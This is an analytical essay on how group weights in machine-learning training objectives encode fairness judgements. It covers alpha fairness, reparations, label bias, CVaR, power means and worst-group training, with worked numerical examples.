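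Turning priority into a weight requires a rule for how fast the importance of a benefit falls as wellbeing rises. Chen and colleagues examine a well-known family of such rules called alpha fairness, which sums u^(1 − α) / (1 − α) over everyone, where u is a person's wellbeing (at α = 1 it sums logarithms). At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum of wellbeing, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. For small losses, a person's weight is proportional to u^(−α). If B's members have half the wellbeing of A's, then at α = 1 one error in B counts as much as two in A, which gives B a weight of 0.18. At α = 2 it counts as much as four, which gives B a weight of 0.31. Uniform weights require an α of about 3.2.

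α expresses how much priority someone thinks the worse off should have, so no measurement can settle it. Measuring wellbeing also causes problems. The formula works only for positive values, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's wellbeing if necessary, but the constant changes the weights. If A's wellbeing is 2 and B's is 1, an error in B counts four times as much as one in A at α = 2. Adding 1 to both gives 3 and 2, which reduces the ratio to 2.25.

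Chen and colleagues apply the rule to selection, such as choosing whom to interview. If one place is left, a member of A with a wellbeing of 2 might gain 1 from it, and a member of B with a wellbeing of 1 might gain 0.6. The place goes to A at α = 0 because the gain is larger, but to B at α = 1 because log(1.6/1) is larger than log(3/2). Raising α generally increases the share of the disadvantaged group selected, but in the mortgage scenario that share never passes two thirds, because approval would harm everyone else in the group. Giving a group priority means giving more weight to what happens to its members, which doesn't always mean approving more of them.

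The extra weight should end when B's members are no longer worse off in their lives overall, however well or badly the model works for them. A lender's model might make most of its errors about wealthy people with irregular incomes. The priority view would then favour the worse-off group, even though its error rate is lower. This differs from objectives that raise a group's weight because its losses are high.

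Saez and Stantcheva (2016) present a more general method from economics in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*. They multiply each person's gain or loss from a tax reform by a weight that reflects society's idea of fairness and is separate from the person's own utility. Different weights can represent a concern for poverty, a belief in equal opportunity or a libertarian view. They call a tax system optimal if no small, budget-neutral reform can raise the sum of the weighted gains and losses. Because the method works with almost any view of fairness, a developer can't use it to decide which group to favour or by how much.

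Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that such weights can rank policies inconsistently. Something similar can happen in machine learning if a developer recomputes the weights after every change. Suppose a rule gives B a weight of 0.5 when its error rate is more than twice A's, and 0.1 otherwise. With model 1 in use, B's weight is 0.5, and switching to model 2 is an improvement. After the switch, B's weight falls to 0.1, and switching back to model 1 is also an improvement. Fixed weights avoid this cycle because they rank all the models by the same weighted sum.

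### Repairing an injustice

A bank that spent years wrongly refusing loans to members of group B may owe them something, whatever their incomes are now. How much it owes depends on the wrong and on how much of it the bank has already compensated for. This determines a total amount of benefit, not how much weight to give errors affecting B.

Suppose the bank's bias caused 60 wrong refusals, and the bank now applies its model to the whole population once a year. Choosing model 2 over model 1 spares B 12 errors a year. If each spared error makes up for one past refusal, the bank will have made up for all 60 after five years. Any weight on B above 0.25 selects model 2, so a weight of 0.9 takes as long as a weight of 0.3. (If the bank could choose from a continuous range of models, a larger weight would make up for the refusals sooner.) After five years this reason for extra weight no longer applies,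 even if B is still poorer than A. A separate argument, that the worse off should have priority, might then justify some extra weight.

Extra weight is a clumsy way to make up for past refusals, because the people who benefit each year may not be the ones the bank refused. Model 2 also makes 36 more errors a year in group A, or 180 over the five years, and the people who suffer them weren't responsible for those refusals. If the bank still has the records, it could reopen the old applications or pay compensation. Extra weight makes more sense when the records are gone, or when the damage spread well beyond the applicants, for instance because whole neighbourhoods went without credit.

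### Correcting the sample

Raising the weight of a group that the training data under-represent does not favour the group if the new weight only corrects for the shortfall. In Asiaee and Aryan's health example, a minority makes up 10% of the data but 30% of the region's population, so a weight of 0.3 counts everyone in the region equally. The size of the correction depends on these two shares, and the correction should end once the data match the population.

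A developer may have this reason and others at once, in which case the factors multiply:

ν_B / ν_A = (p_B / p_A) × (harm of an error in B / harm of an error in A) × (priority of B / priority of A)

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population that the model will serve. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, errors do twice as much harm in B, and B gets no extra priority, then the ratio of B's weight to A's is 0.6/0.7, so B's weight is 0.46. This looks like counting B's errors nearly eight times as much as A's when compared with B's 10% share of the sample, but it is only twice as much when compared with B's 30% share of the population served. Reporting each factor separately would let others challenge the estimate of harm without also challenging the correction of the sample.

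### Equal status

Many people will object that everyone has the same moral status, so the same error should count the same no matter who suffers it. The strength of this objection depends on the reason for giving one group's errors extra weight.

The objection that unequal weights treat people unequally has little force against weights based on harm. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth defends income weights on grounds of equality, because they make a dollar's worth of impact represent the same amount of welfare whatever a person's income. On this view, an unweighted sum treats people unequally because it counts a poor person's welfare less than a rich person's. A plain count of errors has the same problem when some errors ruin people and others only annoy them.

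Priority to the worse off is harder to defend against the objection. If two people suffer the same loss of wellbeing, the total gives more weight to the worse-off person's loss. A defender can answer that the rule is the same for everybody, since any member of A whose life went as badly would get the same weight. That is a kind of equality, but anyone who thinks equal losses must count equally will still reject priority. Harsanyi's observer would accept extra weight for a greater harm, but not for an equal harm to someone who is worse off.

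One way to tell whether extra weight for group B reflects a reason or a prejudice is to imagine that A and B exchanged circumstances, including their incomes, histories and exposure to harm. The weight is based on those circumstances if it would move to A, but it is favouritism if it would stay with B. A feeling that some people are more important to treat well fails this test unless it is based on their circumstances.

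### Group membership as a stand-in for disadvantage

Even a good reason to count a group's errors more may apply to only some of its members. Suppose an error does twice as much harm to a poor person as to anyone else, and that half of B's 100 members are poor (50 people) but only a fifth of A's 900 (180 people). Doubling the weight of everyone in B gives extra weight to 50 people who aren't poor and misses the 180 poor people in A, who are 78% of all the poor people in the two groups.

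It also exaggerates the difference between the groups. If errors fall evenly within each group, the average harm of an error is 1.2 in A and 1.5 in B, which is only 1.25 times as much. That gives B a weight of 0.12, barely above its population share. Doubling the weight of each poor person would be better, because B would get the same 0.12 in total but the extra weight would go to the people whom errors harm more.

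Tax economists raise this worry about "tagging", which means taxing people by traits such as age or height as well as by income. People in the same economic position may resent the state treating them differently because of a trait they can't change. In slides on their paper, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) list this objection among the concerns that the standard approach to welfare cannot capture.

Two arguments support weighting errors by group rather than by each person's income or wealth. First, the data often don't record income or wealth, and group membership is the only information available. Second, some harms follow from membership itself. A landlord who discriminates against group B will turn away its wealthy members too, so an error that forces someone to look for a new home may be worse for anyone in B. The second argument applies only to harms of this kind, and a developer who uses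 it should be able to name them.

### When the labels are biased

Extra weight lowers a group's measured error. That is a benefit only if the measurements are right.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) discusses a failure that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered in an algorithm affecting millions of patients in the United States. The algorithm was meant to direct the sickest patients into a programme of extra care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead of their health. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, this choice produced large racial disparities in enrolment.

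Giving Black patients' errors more weight could have made the model's predictions of their needs less accurate. For example, a patient might need care that costs 10 units but have a recorded cost of 7 because they were undertreated. If the model predicts 8, its squared error is 1 against the recorded cost and 4 against the cost of the care the patient needs. More weight on such patients would pull the prediction towards 7, where the first error would fall to 0 but the second would rise to 9.

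Rambachan and colleagues divide a difference in average predictions between two groups into three parts: a real difference in outcomes, a difference in how well the data measure those outcomes, and a difference in how accurately the algorithm estimates what the data contain. Group weights affect only the last part, so it makes sense to find out how large that part is before debating the weights.

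Bias in the records doesn't always work against the group. Suppose judges are stricter with Black defendants and release them only if they are very unlikely to miss their court date. The records then show released Black defendants missing court less often than released white defendants, and an algorithm trained on these records will make more favourable predictions for Black defendants. Rambachan and colleagues cite a result that, under fairly general conditions, more discriminatory judges lead to an algorithm more favourable to the group they discriminate against. The result applies when data exist only for people the judge released and the judge had information that the algorithm lacks. A developer who raised the group's weight because they assumed this bias hurt it would have the direction of the effect wrong.

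### Weights on decisions instead of training

Some economists would leave the training unchanged and favour a group when using the predictions. In Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, a social planner uses predictions to fill a limited number of places, such as jobs or loans. The planner multiplies each person's expected outcome, such as productivity or the chance of repaying, by an explicit welfare weight for their group, then fills the places from the highest result down.

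If the weight is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the last person admitted from A has an expected outcome of 0.6, the cut-off for B is 0.3. The weights lower the cut-off for B without changing the predictions. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance". However much the planner cares about B, she wants the most accurate predictions possible and gives the algorithm every feature, including group membership. This holds even with biased labels, as long as they carry some information. In the health example, a planner who knew that recorded costs understated B's needs by 30% could divide the accurate prediction of 7 by 0.7 to get 10.

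Rambachan and colleagues assume an algorithm that sees group membership and, given enough data, learns the right average for each kind of person in each group, so it doesn't have to trade one group's accuracy against another's. The one-number model does have to make that tradeoff, because it gives everyone the same prediction. Cut-offs can't undo the compromise afterwards, since a single shared prediction leaves the planner no way to tell applicants within a group apart.

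If the law allows both the prediction and the decision to use group membership, a developer with a flexible enough model should therefore apply any extra weight through the decision cut-offs rather than in training. The cut-offs are also visible, so anyone can ask whether 0.3 for one group and 0.6 for the other is justified, whereas the effect of a training weight is spread over the whole model.

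The planner's weights still need a justification. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that members of the disadvantaged group may have lower utility to begin with, because of discrimination or existing inequality, but they take the size of the weights as given. They also let the weights depend on other observed features, which would address the objection that group membership is a poor measure of disadvantage. They assume that society agrees on which outcome matters. This assumption is important in the case of the health algorithm, where insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself.

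When private firms make the decisions, Rambachan and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to fully disclose the data, the training and the decision rule, and then let them use any feature that helps predict the outcome. Under their assumptions, this removes discrimination from the market. But the regulator in that part of the model wants only to prevent discrimination, so the result doesn't cover how to make firms give a disadvantaged group extra weight.

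### Welfare sums and fairness constraints

The position paper *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) argues more broadly that learning algorithms should aim directly at good social outcomes rather than rely on accuracy to produce them. Much of the research on fair algorithms instead looks for the most accurate model that obeys a fairness rule. One such rule, equalised odds, requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each decision, whichever group they belong to.

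Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare the two routes. Their welfare designer imagines someone who doesn't yet know which group they will belong to and dislikes the risk of being in the worse-served one. The designer applies a curve that favors equal results to each group's utility, then averages the groups by population share. With a square-root curve and two groups of equal size, utilities of 2 and 2 score higher than utilities of 1 and 3, although the totals are the same.

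Their main example has two equally large groups of patients. Say that 80 of the 100 people in one group need treatment and 20 of the 100 in the other, and that the algorithm can see only which group a patient is in. The welfare designer treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which gives the right decision for 80 people in each. Any positive group weights would lead to the same policy, because it is the best one available for each group.

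Yet the policy violates equalised odds as much as possible, because every patient who needs treatment gets it in one group and none does in the other. To satisfy equalised odds, the algorithm has to treat both groups at the same rate, which reduces its correct decisions from 160 to 100 out of 200. Liang and Lu show that the more the welfare designer dislikes inequality between groups, the more she minds this.

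Liang and Lu also prove that for any welfare designer of this kind and any designer who follows one of four standard fairness rules, there is some population in which the two choose differently, although they may agree in others. They conclude that fairness rules need their own justification, not that the rules are misguided.

One such justification in this example might be that the 20 people in the second group who need treatment but don't get it have a serious complaint, which the welfare sum counts only as 20 errors. But the sum also counts a missed treatment as no worse than an unnecessary one, which is rarely true in medicine. If a missed treatment is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary one, the 20 missed treatments outweigh 80 unnecessary ones, and the welfare designer treats everyone in both groups. The more accurate loss therefore leads to a policy that satisfies equalised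 odds without giving either group extra weight.

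## Objectives that set the weights from the losses

In all the schemes so far, someone fixes the weights before training, by counting people or by judging how much harm an error does. In another approach, the developer chooses starting weights and a rule that raises a group's weight during training when its risk is high compared with the other groups'. The starting weights often affect the trained model at least as much as the rule does, although part of the approach's appeal is that it seems to remove the need to argue about weights.

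### A penalty on the gap

The simplest rule adds a penalty for inequality to the ordinary risk:

0.9 × L_A + 0.1 × L_B + μ × |L_B − L_A|

where μ (mu) sets the strength of the penalty. Like the penalty γ on skewed groups, it moves weight from A to B while B has the higher risk, which leaves weights of 0.9 − μ and 0.1 + μ. With μ = 0.15, B's weight is 0.25 and models 1 and 2 tie. With μ = 0.4, the weights are uniform. A developer who adds a fairness penalty of 0.4 and one who weights the two groups equally are therefore minimising the same total, as long as B stays worse off.

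The penalty and fixed weights behave differently once the risks are equal. In the one-number model with equally predictable groups, θ rises from 1 to 5 as μ rises from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 5 however large μ becomes. If θ went above 5, A would have the higher risk, and the penalty would move weight back to A. Fixed weights can take θ past 5, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give θ = 9.

### Levelling down

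If μ is above 0.9 and B has the higher risk, A's weight is negative, so the total falls when A's risk rises. For example, a model with risks of 0.29 for A and 0.31 for B is worse for both groups than model 1, whose risks are 0.10 and 0.30, but at μ = 1 its total is lower (0.312 against 0.320). Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making an outcome more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

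A much smaller penalty can cause the same problem when A has the higher risk, because the penalty then takes weight from B, whose weight is only 0.1 to begin with. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.20 in both groups, and a change would lower B's risk to 0.10 and leave A's the same. With μ = 0.3, the change would raise the total from 0.20 to 0.22. Training would therefore reject an improvement for the minority because of a penalty meant to protect it. To rule this out whichever group is worse off, μ must be no larger than the smaller group's population share, here 0.1.

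This violates monotonicity, another of the axioms that Williamson and Menon list. Monotonicity requires that the total not rise if no group's risk rises. Their own penalty, λ times the standard deviation of the group risks, can violate it. Under proportional weights the standard deviation is 0.3 times the gap, so the example above is their penalty with λ = 1.

This aggregator fails monotonicity, but they mistakenly write that it fails convexity. Convexity requires that blending two lists of group risks never gives a total above the same blend of their totals, and an average plus a standard deviation always meets that requirement. By a theorem they quote, monotonicity requires that the penalty never exceed the distance between the average risk and the highest one. In the example, the average is 0.19 and the highest risk is 0.20, so the penalty can be at most 0.01, but it is 0.03.

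The failure also makes training harder. Training can reliably find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a negative weight turns a group's bowl upside down. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out that algorithms for equalising error rates generally need negative weights. With linear regression, they could run such an algorithm meaningfully only on data where the weights happened to stay positive.

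Whether levelling down can help anyone depends on the application. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of abuse, where most of the families involved may be disadvantaged. Making the predictions worse for some of these families helps nobody. But when people compete for jobs and a model recognises qualified members of A more reliably than qualified members of B, members of A get jobs that would otherwise go to members of B, so more errors about A could help B. B's error rate doesn't measure that benefit, so a developer who cares about it would do better to measure who gets the jobs.

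### Who gains from a fairer classifier?

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat a positive decision, such as a loan approval, as a good that a classifier distributes. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision, so a mistaken approval counts as a gain.

Hu and Chen first work backwards from decisions to weights. They consider a planner who has a limited number of loans and wants to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility. They show that, for any set of decisions a trained classifier makes, some set of welfare weights would lead the planner to the same decisions. In their solution, a person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person gains from a loan. If a bank approves someone who would gain 1 unit and refuses someone who would gain 2, the planner could make the same choice only if the first person's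 utility had at least twice the weight of the second's.

This is a good way to question a bank, but when decisions are yes or no, it can't identify the exact weights because many sets of weights support the same outcome. In the example, ratios of 2, 5 and 100 would all support the same decisions. The decisions rule out some values the bank might hold but don't show which of the others it holds.

Hu and Chen then study a support vector machine with a fairness constraint, which limits how strongly people's scores vary with their group. They follow each person's decision as the constraint tightens. Over some ranges, tightening the constraint raises the training loss without changing anyone's decision. At certain points, tightening it takes a positive decision away from one person without giving one to anyone else. They ran the analysis with men and women as the groups on Adult, a standard dataset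 of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Welfare in the two groups moved up and down as the constraint tightened, and some strict settings were Pareto-dominated, meaning that a looser setting made someone better off and no one worse off.

Their result doesn't apply directly to error rates, because some of the positive decisions a group loses may have been mistakes. But it does mean that using a stricter setting on a fairness measure doesn't replace checking what happens to each group.

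### Penalties that keep every weight positive

A gap penalty can satisfy monotonicity if it is small enough. Finance has a well-developed theory of such aggregators, called coherent risk measures, which banks use to summarise possible losses. Each one computes the weighted average risk under every weighting in an allowed set, none with negative weights, and reports the largest result. That result comes from the allowed weighting that puts the most weight on the high-risk groups, so the weights depend on the losses. How far they can move from their starting values depends on the set, which the developer builds around those values.

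Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use an aggregator that, for two groups, comes to

ν_A × L_A + ν_B × L_B + κ × ν_A × ν_B × |L_B − L_A|

with κ (kappa) between 0 and 1. This is the gap penalty again, with μ equal to κ × ν_A × ν_B. If the starting weights are proportional, the product of the two weights is 0.09, so even the strongest penalty raises B's weight only to 0.19. Model 1 still has the lower total, because model 2 needs a weight of more than 0.25 on B. If the starting weights are uniform, the product is 0.25, and B's weight can reach 0.75.

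In an earlier paper, *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, Dentcheva and Tian (2025) apply the same kind of aggregator to outcome classes. They argue that developers no longer need to worry about choosing weights unless they have a reason to emphasise a particular class. That seems too optimistic for groups of unequal size. With proportional starting weights, going from no penalty to the strongest one adds 0.09 to B's weight, while switching to uniform starting weights adds 0.4 before any penalty applies.

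The 2026 classifier applies the aggregator in three layers, first across the people in each group, then across groups with the same true outcome, and finally across outcomes. Dentcheva and Tian measure its fairness by dividing the lowest true positive rate of any group (the fraction of actual positives that the model finds) by the highest, so 1 means equality. On Adult, with three racial groups, the ratio averaged 0.74 for a plain support vector machine and 0.88 for their classifier, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.789. With men and women as the groups, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the kind of constraint that Hu and Chen studied did about as well.

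They also trained on Californian records of public health insurance and tested on eight states, including California. Across five racial groups, the ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.82 on average and improved in every state. F1 improved in five states but fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas (from 0.67 to 0.64 in Texas). However, comparing the method with a plain support vector machine doesn't isolate the effect of the group weights, because the other two layers also change how much each example counts.

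### Averaging over the worst-served people

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is another coherent risk measure. It ranks people by their group's risk and averages that risk over only the worst-served part of the population. The level α sets how much of the population to discard. At α = 0.5, with proportional starting weights, the worst-served half of the 1,000 people consists of all 100 members of B and 400 members of A, so the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

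Williamson and Menon, who proposed CVaR as a fairness objective, train with an equivalent formula:

CVaR = minimum over ρ of [ρ + (1 / (1 − α)) × sum over groups of ν_s × max(L_s − ρ, 0)]

Here ρ (rho) is a threshold, and only groups with a risk above it add to the sum. Training adjusts ρ and the model together, and the problem stays convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

No group's weight can exceed ν_s / (1 − α). CVaR gives the group with the highest risk as much weight as this cap allows, then moves to the next group, until the weights sum to 1. While B has the higher risk, its weight is as follows:

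| α | Weight on B, proportional start | Weight on B, uniform start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, starting from proportional weights gives totals of 0.140 for model 1 and 0.148 for model 2, so model 1 is better. Starting from uniform weights gives 0.30 and 0.18, so model 2 is better. Because the result depends on the starting weights, reporting only α does not fully specify the objective.

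With proportional starting weights, CVaR also reacts much faster to errors in the majority than in the minority. A's weight reaches 1 at α = 0.1 if A has the higher risk, but B's reaches 1 only at α = 0.9 if B does. At α = 0.5, model 1 therefore has a CVaR of 0.14, but swapping its two risks raises the CVaR to 0.30. Law invariance permits this difference. Someone who adopts CVaR to protect a small minority should probably not start from population shares unless α is very high.

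For n equally weighted groups, CVaR averages the losses of the worst n × (1 − α), so with ten groups and α = 0.8 it averages the worst two. (Williamson and Menon print n × α, which conflicts with their own definition because it would average all ten groups as α approached 1, when only the worst should remain.) If n × (1 − α) isn't whole, the last group included gets a partial weight. At α = 0.75, the three worst of the ten groups get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

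Williamson and Menon tested CVaR at nine levels of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, on a synthetic dataset and on Adult, where the groups were men and women. They trained linear classifiers on 100 random splits of the data. As α rose, both accuracy and the gap between the groups' true positive rates fell. On a single split, the trade-off was about as good as that of an existing method that constrains fairness directly.

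The experiment tests nine levels of α but at most five different objectives. Its formula weights the groups uniformly, so with two groups the cap already reaches 1 at α = 0.5. The five levels from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore share the same objective, minimising the larger of the two risks. Any differences among those five must come from something else, such as how training was tuned.

### Power means

CVaR changes the weights abruptly when two groups swap places in the ranking. A power mean changes them smoothly:

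M_p = (sum over groups of ν_s × L_s^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the largest group risk. To see the weights, ask how much M_p rises when one group's risk rises slightly. The answer is proportional to ν_s × L_s^(p − 1), so a group's effective weight is its starting weight multiplied by a power of its own risk. For model 1, where B's risk is three times A's, the effective weights on A and B are:

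| p | Proportional start | Uniform start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.04, 0.96 |

Two developers who both use p = 2 can thus get exactly opposite weights. For this model, switching from proportional to uniform starting weights has the same effect as raising p by 2.

The effective weights hold only near the model that produced them. At p = 2 with a proportional start, B's effective weight at model 1 is 0.25. Models 1 and 2 would tie if that weight stayed fixed, but it falls to about 0.13 at model 2 as B's risk falls, and model 1 has the lower power mean, 0.134 against 0.144. Model 2 has the lower power mean only when p is above about 2.6. The changing weights can't make training cycle between models, because M_p ranks all the models consistently by giving each one a single value.

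Cousins derives power means from a list of axioms and argues that they are essentially the only reasonable aggregators. One axiom, a strict form of monotonicity, requires the total to fall whenever some group's risk falls and no other group's rises, though he relaxes this when a risk is zero. CVaR doesn't satisfy it, because once B has all the weight, lowering A's risk doesn't change the total. The worst-group objective fails for the same reason, so his axioms allow every finite p from 1 upwards but include the worst-group objective only as a limit.

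Another of his axioms is that a group with the same risk under two models shouldn't affect which model is better. Power means always satisfy this axiom, but CVaR can violate it. Suppose A, B and C have equal weights and the objective is the average of the two highest risks, which is CVaR with α = 1/3. One model has risks of 0.30 in B and 0.10 in C, the other has 0.25 and 0.20, and A's risk is the same under both. If A's risk is 0, the first model is better, with an objective of 0.20 compared with 0.225. If A's risk is 0.40, the second is better, with 0.325 compared with 0.35. It seems odd that A's risk should decide which model is better when the choice makes no difference to A.

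Cousins also warns that the choice between averaging errors and averaging successes matters. Model 1 is correct for 90% of A and 70% of B. B's error rate is three times A's, but its accuracy is only about a fifth lower, so a rule based on ratios shifts far more weight to B when it uses errors. With uniform starting weights, the power mean of the errors at p = 2 gives B a weight of 0.75. Maximising the geometric mean of the accuracies, a common choice in welfare economics, gives B a weight of only 0.56.

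### Training for the worst group

At the extreme, only the largest group risk counts, so the objective no longer depends on the starting weights or the group sizes. The objective is difficult to work with because the worst group can change whenever the model does.

Diana and colleagues handle this by alternating between training and reweighting. They start with the population shares as weights and train a model to minimise the weighted total. They then multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L_s), where η (eta) is a step size, and train again. The final predictor picks at random from all the models trained along the way.

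Suppose only models 1 and 2 are available and η stays at 1. In the first round the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so training selects model 1, with risks of 0.10 and 0.30. The update gives

A: 0.9 × exp(0.10) ≈ 0.995

B: 0.1 × exp(0.30) ≈ 0.135

After rescaling, B's weight is about 0.12. It passes 0.25 after six rounds, and training selects model 2 from the seventh round on. B still has the higher risk, so its weight keeps rising and the model no longer changes. After 100 rounds, the lottery uses model 1 for 6% of decisions and model 2 for the rest, which gives B a risk of about 0.187. With more rounds, that risk approaches 0.18.

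Suppose there were also a model with risks of 0.20 in A and 0.12 in B. Training would then alternate between this model and model 2, because each has its higher risk in a different group. Using the new model a third of the time and model 2 the rest gives both groups a risk of 0.16, lower than the worst-group risk of any single model. Diana and colleagues explain that worst-group training usually ends with at least two groups at equal risk, because by then the worst group's risk can be lowered only by raising another group's.

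They prove that if each round of training finds the exact minimum, the lottery's largest group risk comes within ε of the best possible after ln(K) / (2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. With two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. The standard result behind this count assumes equal starting weights. With starting shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the same argument gives ln(10) in place of ln(2), so training takes about 11,500 rounds to reach the same bound.

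Diana and colleagues credit Martinez and colleagues with proposing minimax fairness for classification. A closely related method for neural networks, group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), came from Shiori Sagawa and colleagues in 2019. Training a large network afresh in every round would cost too much, so group DRO updates the weights as it goes. It takes a small batch of examples, raises the weights of the groups according to their losses in that batch, and then takes a single weighted gradient step. (It can fail in networks large enough to fit every training example.)

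### Worst-group training compared with equal errors

If the aim is to help the group with the most errors, worst-group training has a clear advantage over equalising error rates. Suppose an equal-error model has a risk of g in every group. Worst-group training minimises the highest group risk over the same models, so no group's risk can be above g, and some may be lower.

Diana and colleagues compared the two on real data. One dataset records hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Equalising the errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season and left the other seasons unchanged, which is pure levelling down. The same thing could happen with groups of people, where it would matter morally.

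Worst-group training and equal-error training were both applied to race and sex at once on the COMPAS data about reoffending. Worst-group training brought the largest group error to about 0.325, with other groups as low as 0.295. The equal-error model had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group, so every group, including the worst-served, had a lower error under worst-group training. These are errors on the training data.

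Equality alone may not explain such a large loss. If groups don't overlap and the model is given each person's group, adding errors to the better-served groups would equalise all groups at 0.325. On COMPAS the groups overlapped and the classifiers were linear, which left fewer ways to reach equality. The result is therefore strong evidence against using that method on that data, but weaker evidence against aiming for equal errors.

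A second algorithm from Diana and colleagues minimises the overall risk subject to a ceiling on every group's risk. Each group's weight is its population share plus an extra amount, which grows while the group's risk is above the ceiling and shrinks, to zero if necessary, while it is below. In the one-number model, a ceiling of 49 on excess risk gives θ = 3, the same result as a weight of 0.3 on B. People affected by the model can understand and debate a ceiling such as "no group's error rate may exceed 20%" more easily than a weight.

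A ceiling also works for false positives, where pure worst-group training is useless because a model that labels everyone negative has no false positives in any group. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Lowering that rate to 0.05 raised the overall error to 0.39, and lowering it to zero raised the overall error to 0.44.

### Is this what Rawls meant?

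Williamson and Menon link the worst-group objective to the maximin principle in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Hu and Chen also describe putting all the weight on the worst-off person as Rawlsian. The comparison is right in some respects. Rawls accepted inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, and worst-group training accepts a gap if closing it would not help the group with the highest risk. He also compared the prospects of representative people in different social positions, so group averages suit his approach better than they suit Harsanyi's. Applying maximin to individuals would not work with 0-or-1 loss anyway, because every imperfect model gives somebody a loss of 1, so all imperfect models would tie.

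But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over a whole life. The group with the most errors in one model needn't be the least advantaged in that sense. It would be strange to call worst-group training Rawlsian for the lender whose errors fall mostly on wealthy people with irregular incomes, because it would increase errors about poor people to reduce errors about those wealthy people.

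Rawls's case for caution also depended on the stakes. Someone choosing the rules of a whole society can't risk a terrible outcome in the way that someone choosing a film recommender can. Harsanyi objected that maximin amounts to assuming one will almost certainly be the worst-off person. That objection seems decisive for the film recommender but much less so for a model that helps decide who goes to prison. I think Rawls's argument supports worst-group training only when errors can ruin lives and the worst-served group is also badly off in general, and that the objective needs some other defence in all other cases.

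### When one group is hard to predict

A group can have the highest risk simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. Worst-group training still gives that group more weight, as it would if the model fit the group poorly, and this can produce absurd results.

Take the skewed version of the one-number model, in which only B's outcomes vary, with a variance of 150. B has the higher risk at every θ up to 10, so worst-group training goes all the way to θ = 10, B's best value:

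| θ | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 175 |
| 9 | 81 | 151 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 |

The last step, from 9 to 10, lowers the risk of each of B's 100 members by 1 and raises the risk of each of A's 900 members by 19, so the total increase is 171 times the total decrease. Almost all of B's remaining risk is variation that no θ can remove, but that variation still determines how the model treats A.

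Bad records can have the same effect. If clerks had filled in 40% of B's outcomes by tossing a coin, a perfect model would still appear to be wrong about 20% of B. As long as A's risk was below 0.20, all the weight would stay on B, even though the model could not be improved there.

A cap on the weights limits the damage. CVaR at α = 0.5 with a proportional start never gives B a weight above 0.2, so θ stays at 2 in the example above. This protects A, but it limits the help for B if the model really is underfitting B.

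A more direct remedy is to minimise the larger of the groups' excess risks, which gives θ = 5 however noisy B's outcomes are. This is close to the benchmark that Rothblum and Yona use for overlapping groups. Measuring excess risk requires the developer to train a separate model for each group to find its lowest achievable risk, which is difficult for small groups.

Subtracting the unavoidable part of a group's loss also assumes that nothing could be done about whatever the available models can't predict. B's outcomes may be hard to predict because the bank never collected the information that matters for B, such as rent payments for people who have never had a mortgage. The subtraction would then hide a real disadvantage. Putting all the weight on B wouldn't remove that disadvantage, but collecting the rent records might.

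## What weights achieve with limited data and large networks

The calculations so far assumed that training uses each group's true risk. A developer has only a sample, and the weights multiply the model's errors on that sample. If the sample is small, a larger weight on B also magnifies the effect of which members of B happened to be sampled. If the model is a network large enough to fit every training example, the weights may have no effect on the finished model.

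### How weights shrink a sample

Take a sample of 1,000 people, 900 from A and 100 from B. Uniform weights multiply each example from B by 5 and each example from A by 0.56, so half of the total depends on 100 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for what this costs in precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights on individual examples sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the uniformly weighted average of these 1,000 examples is only as precise as an unweighted average of 360 examples.

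| Weights on A and B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 900 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 800 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 360 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 123 |

Doubling B's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 costs only a tenth of the sample. The price rises steeply after that.

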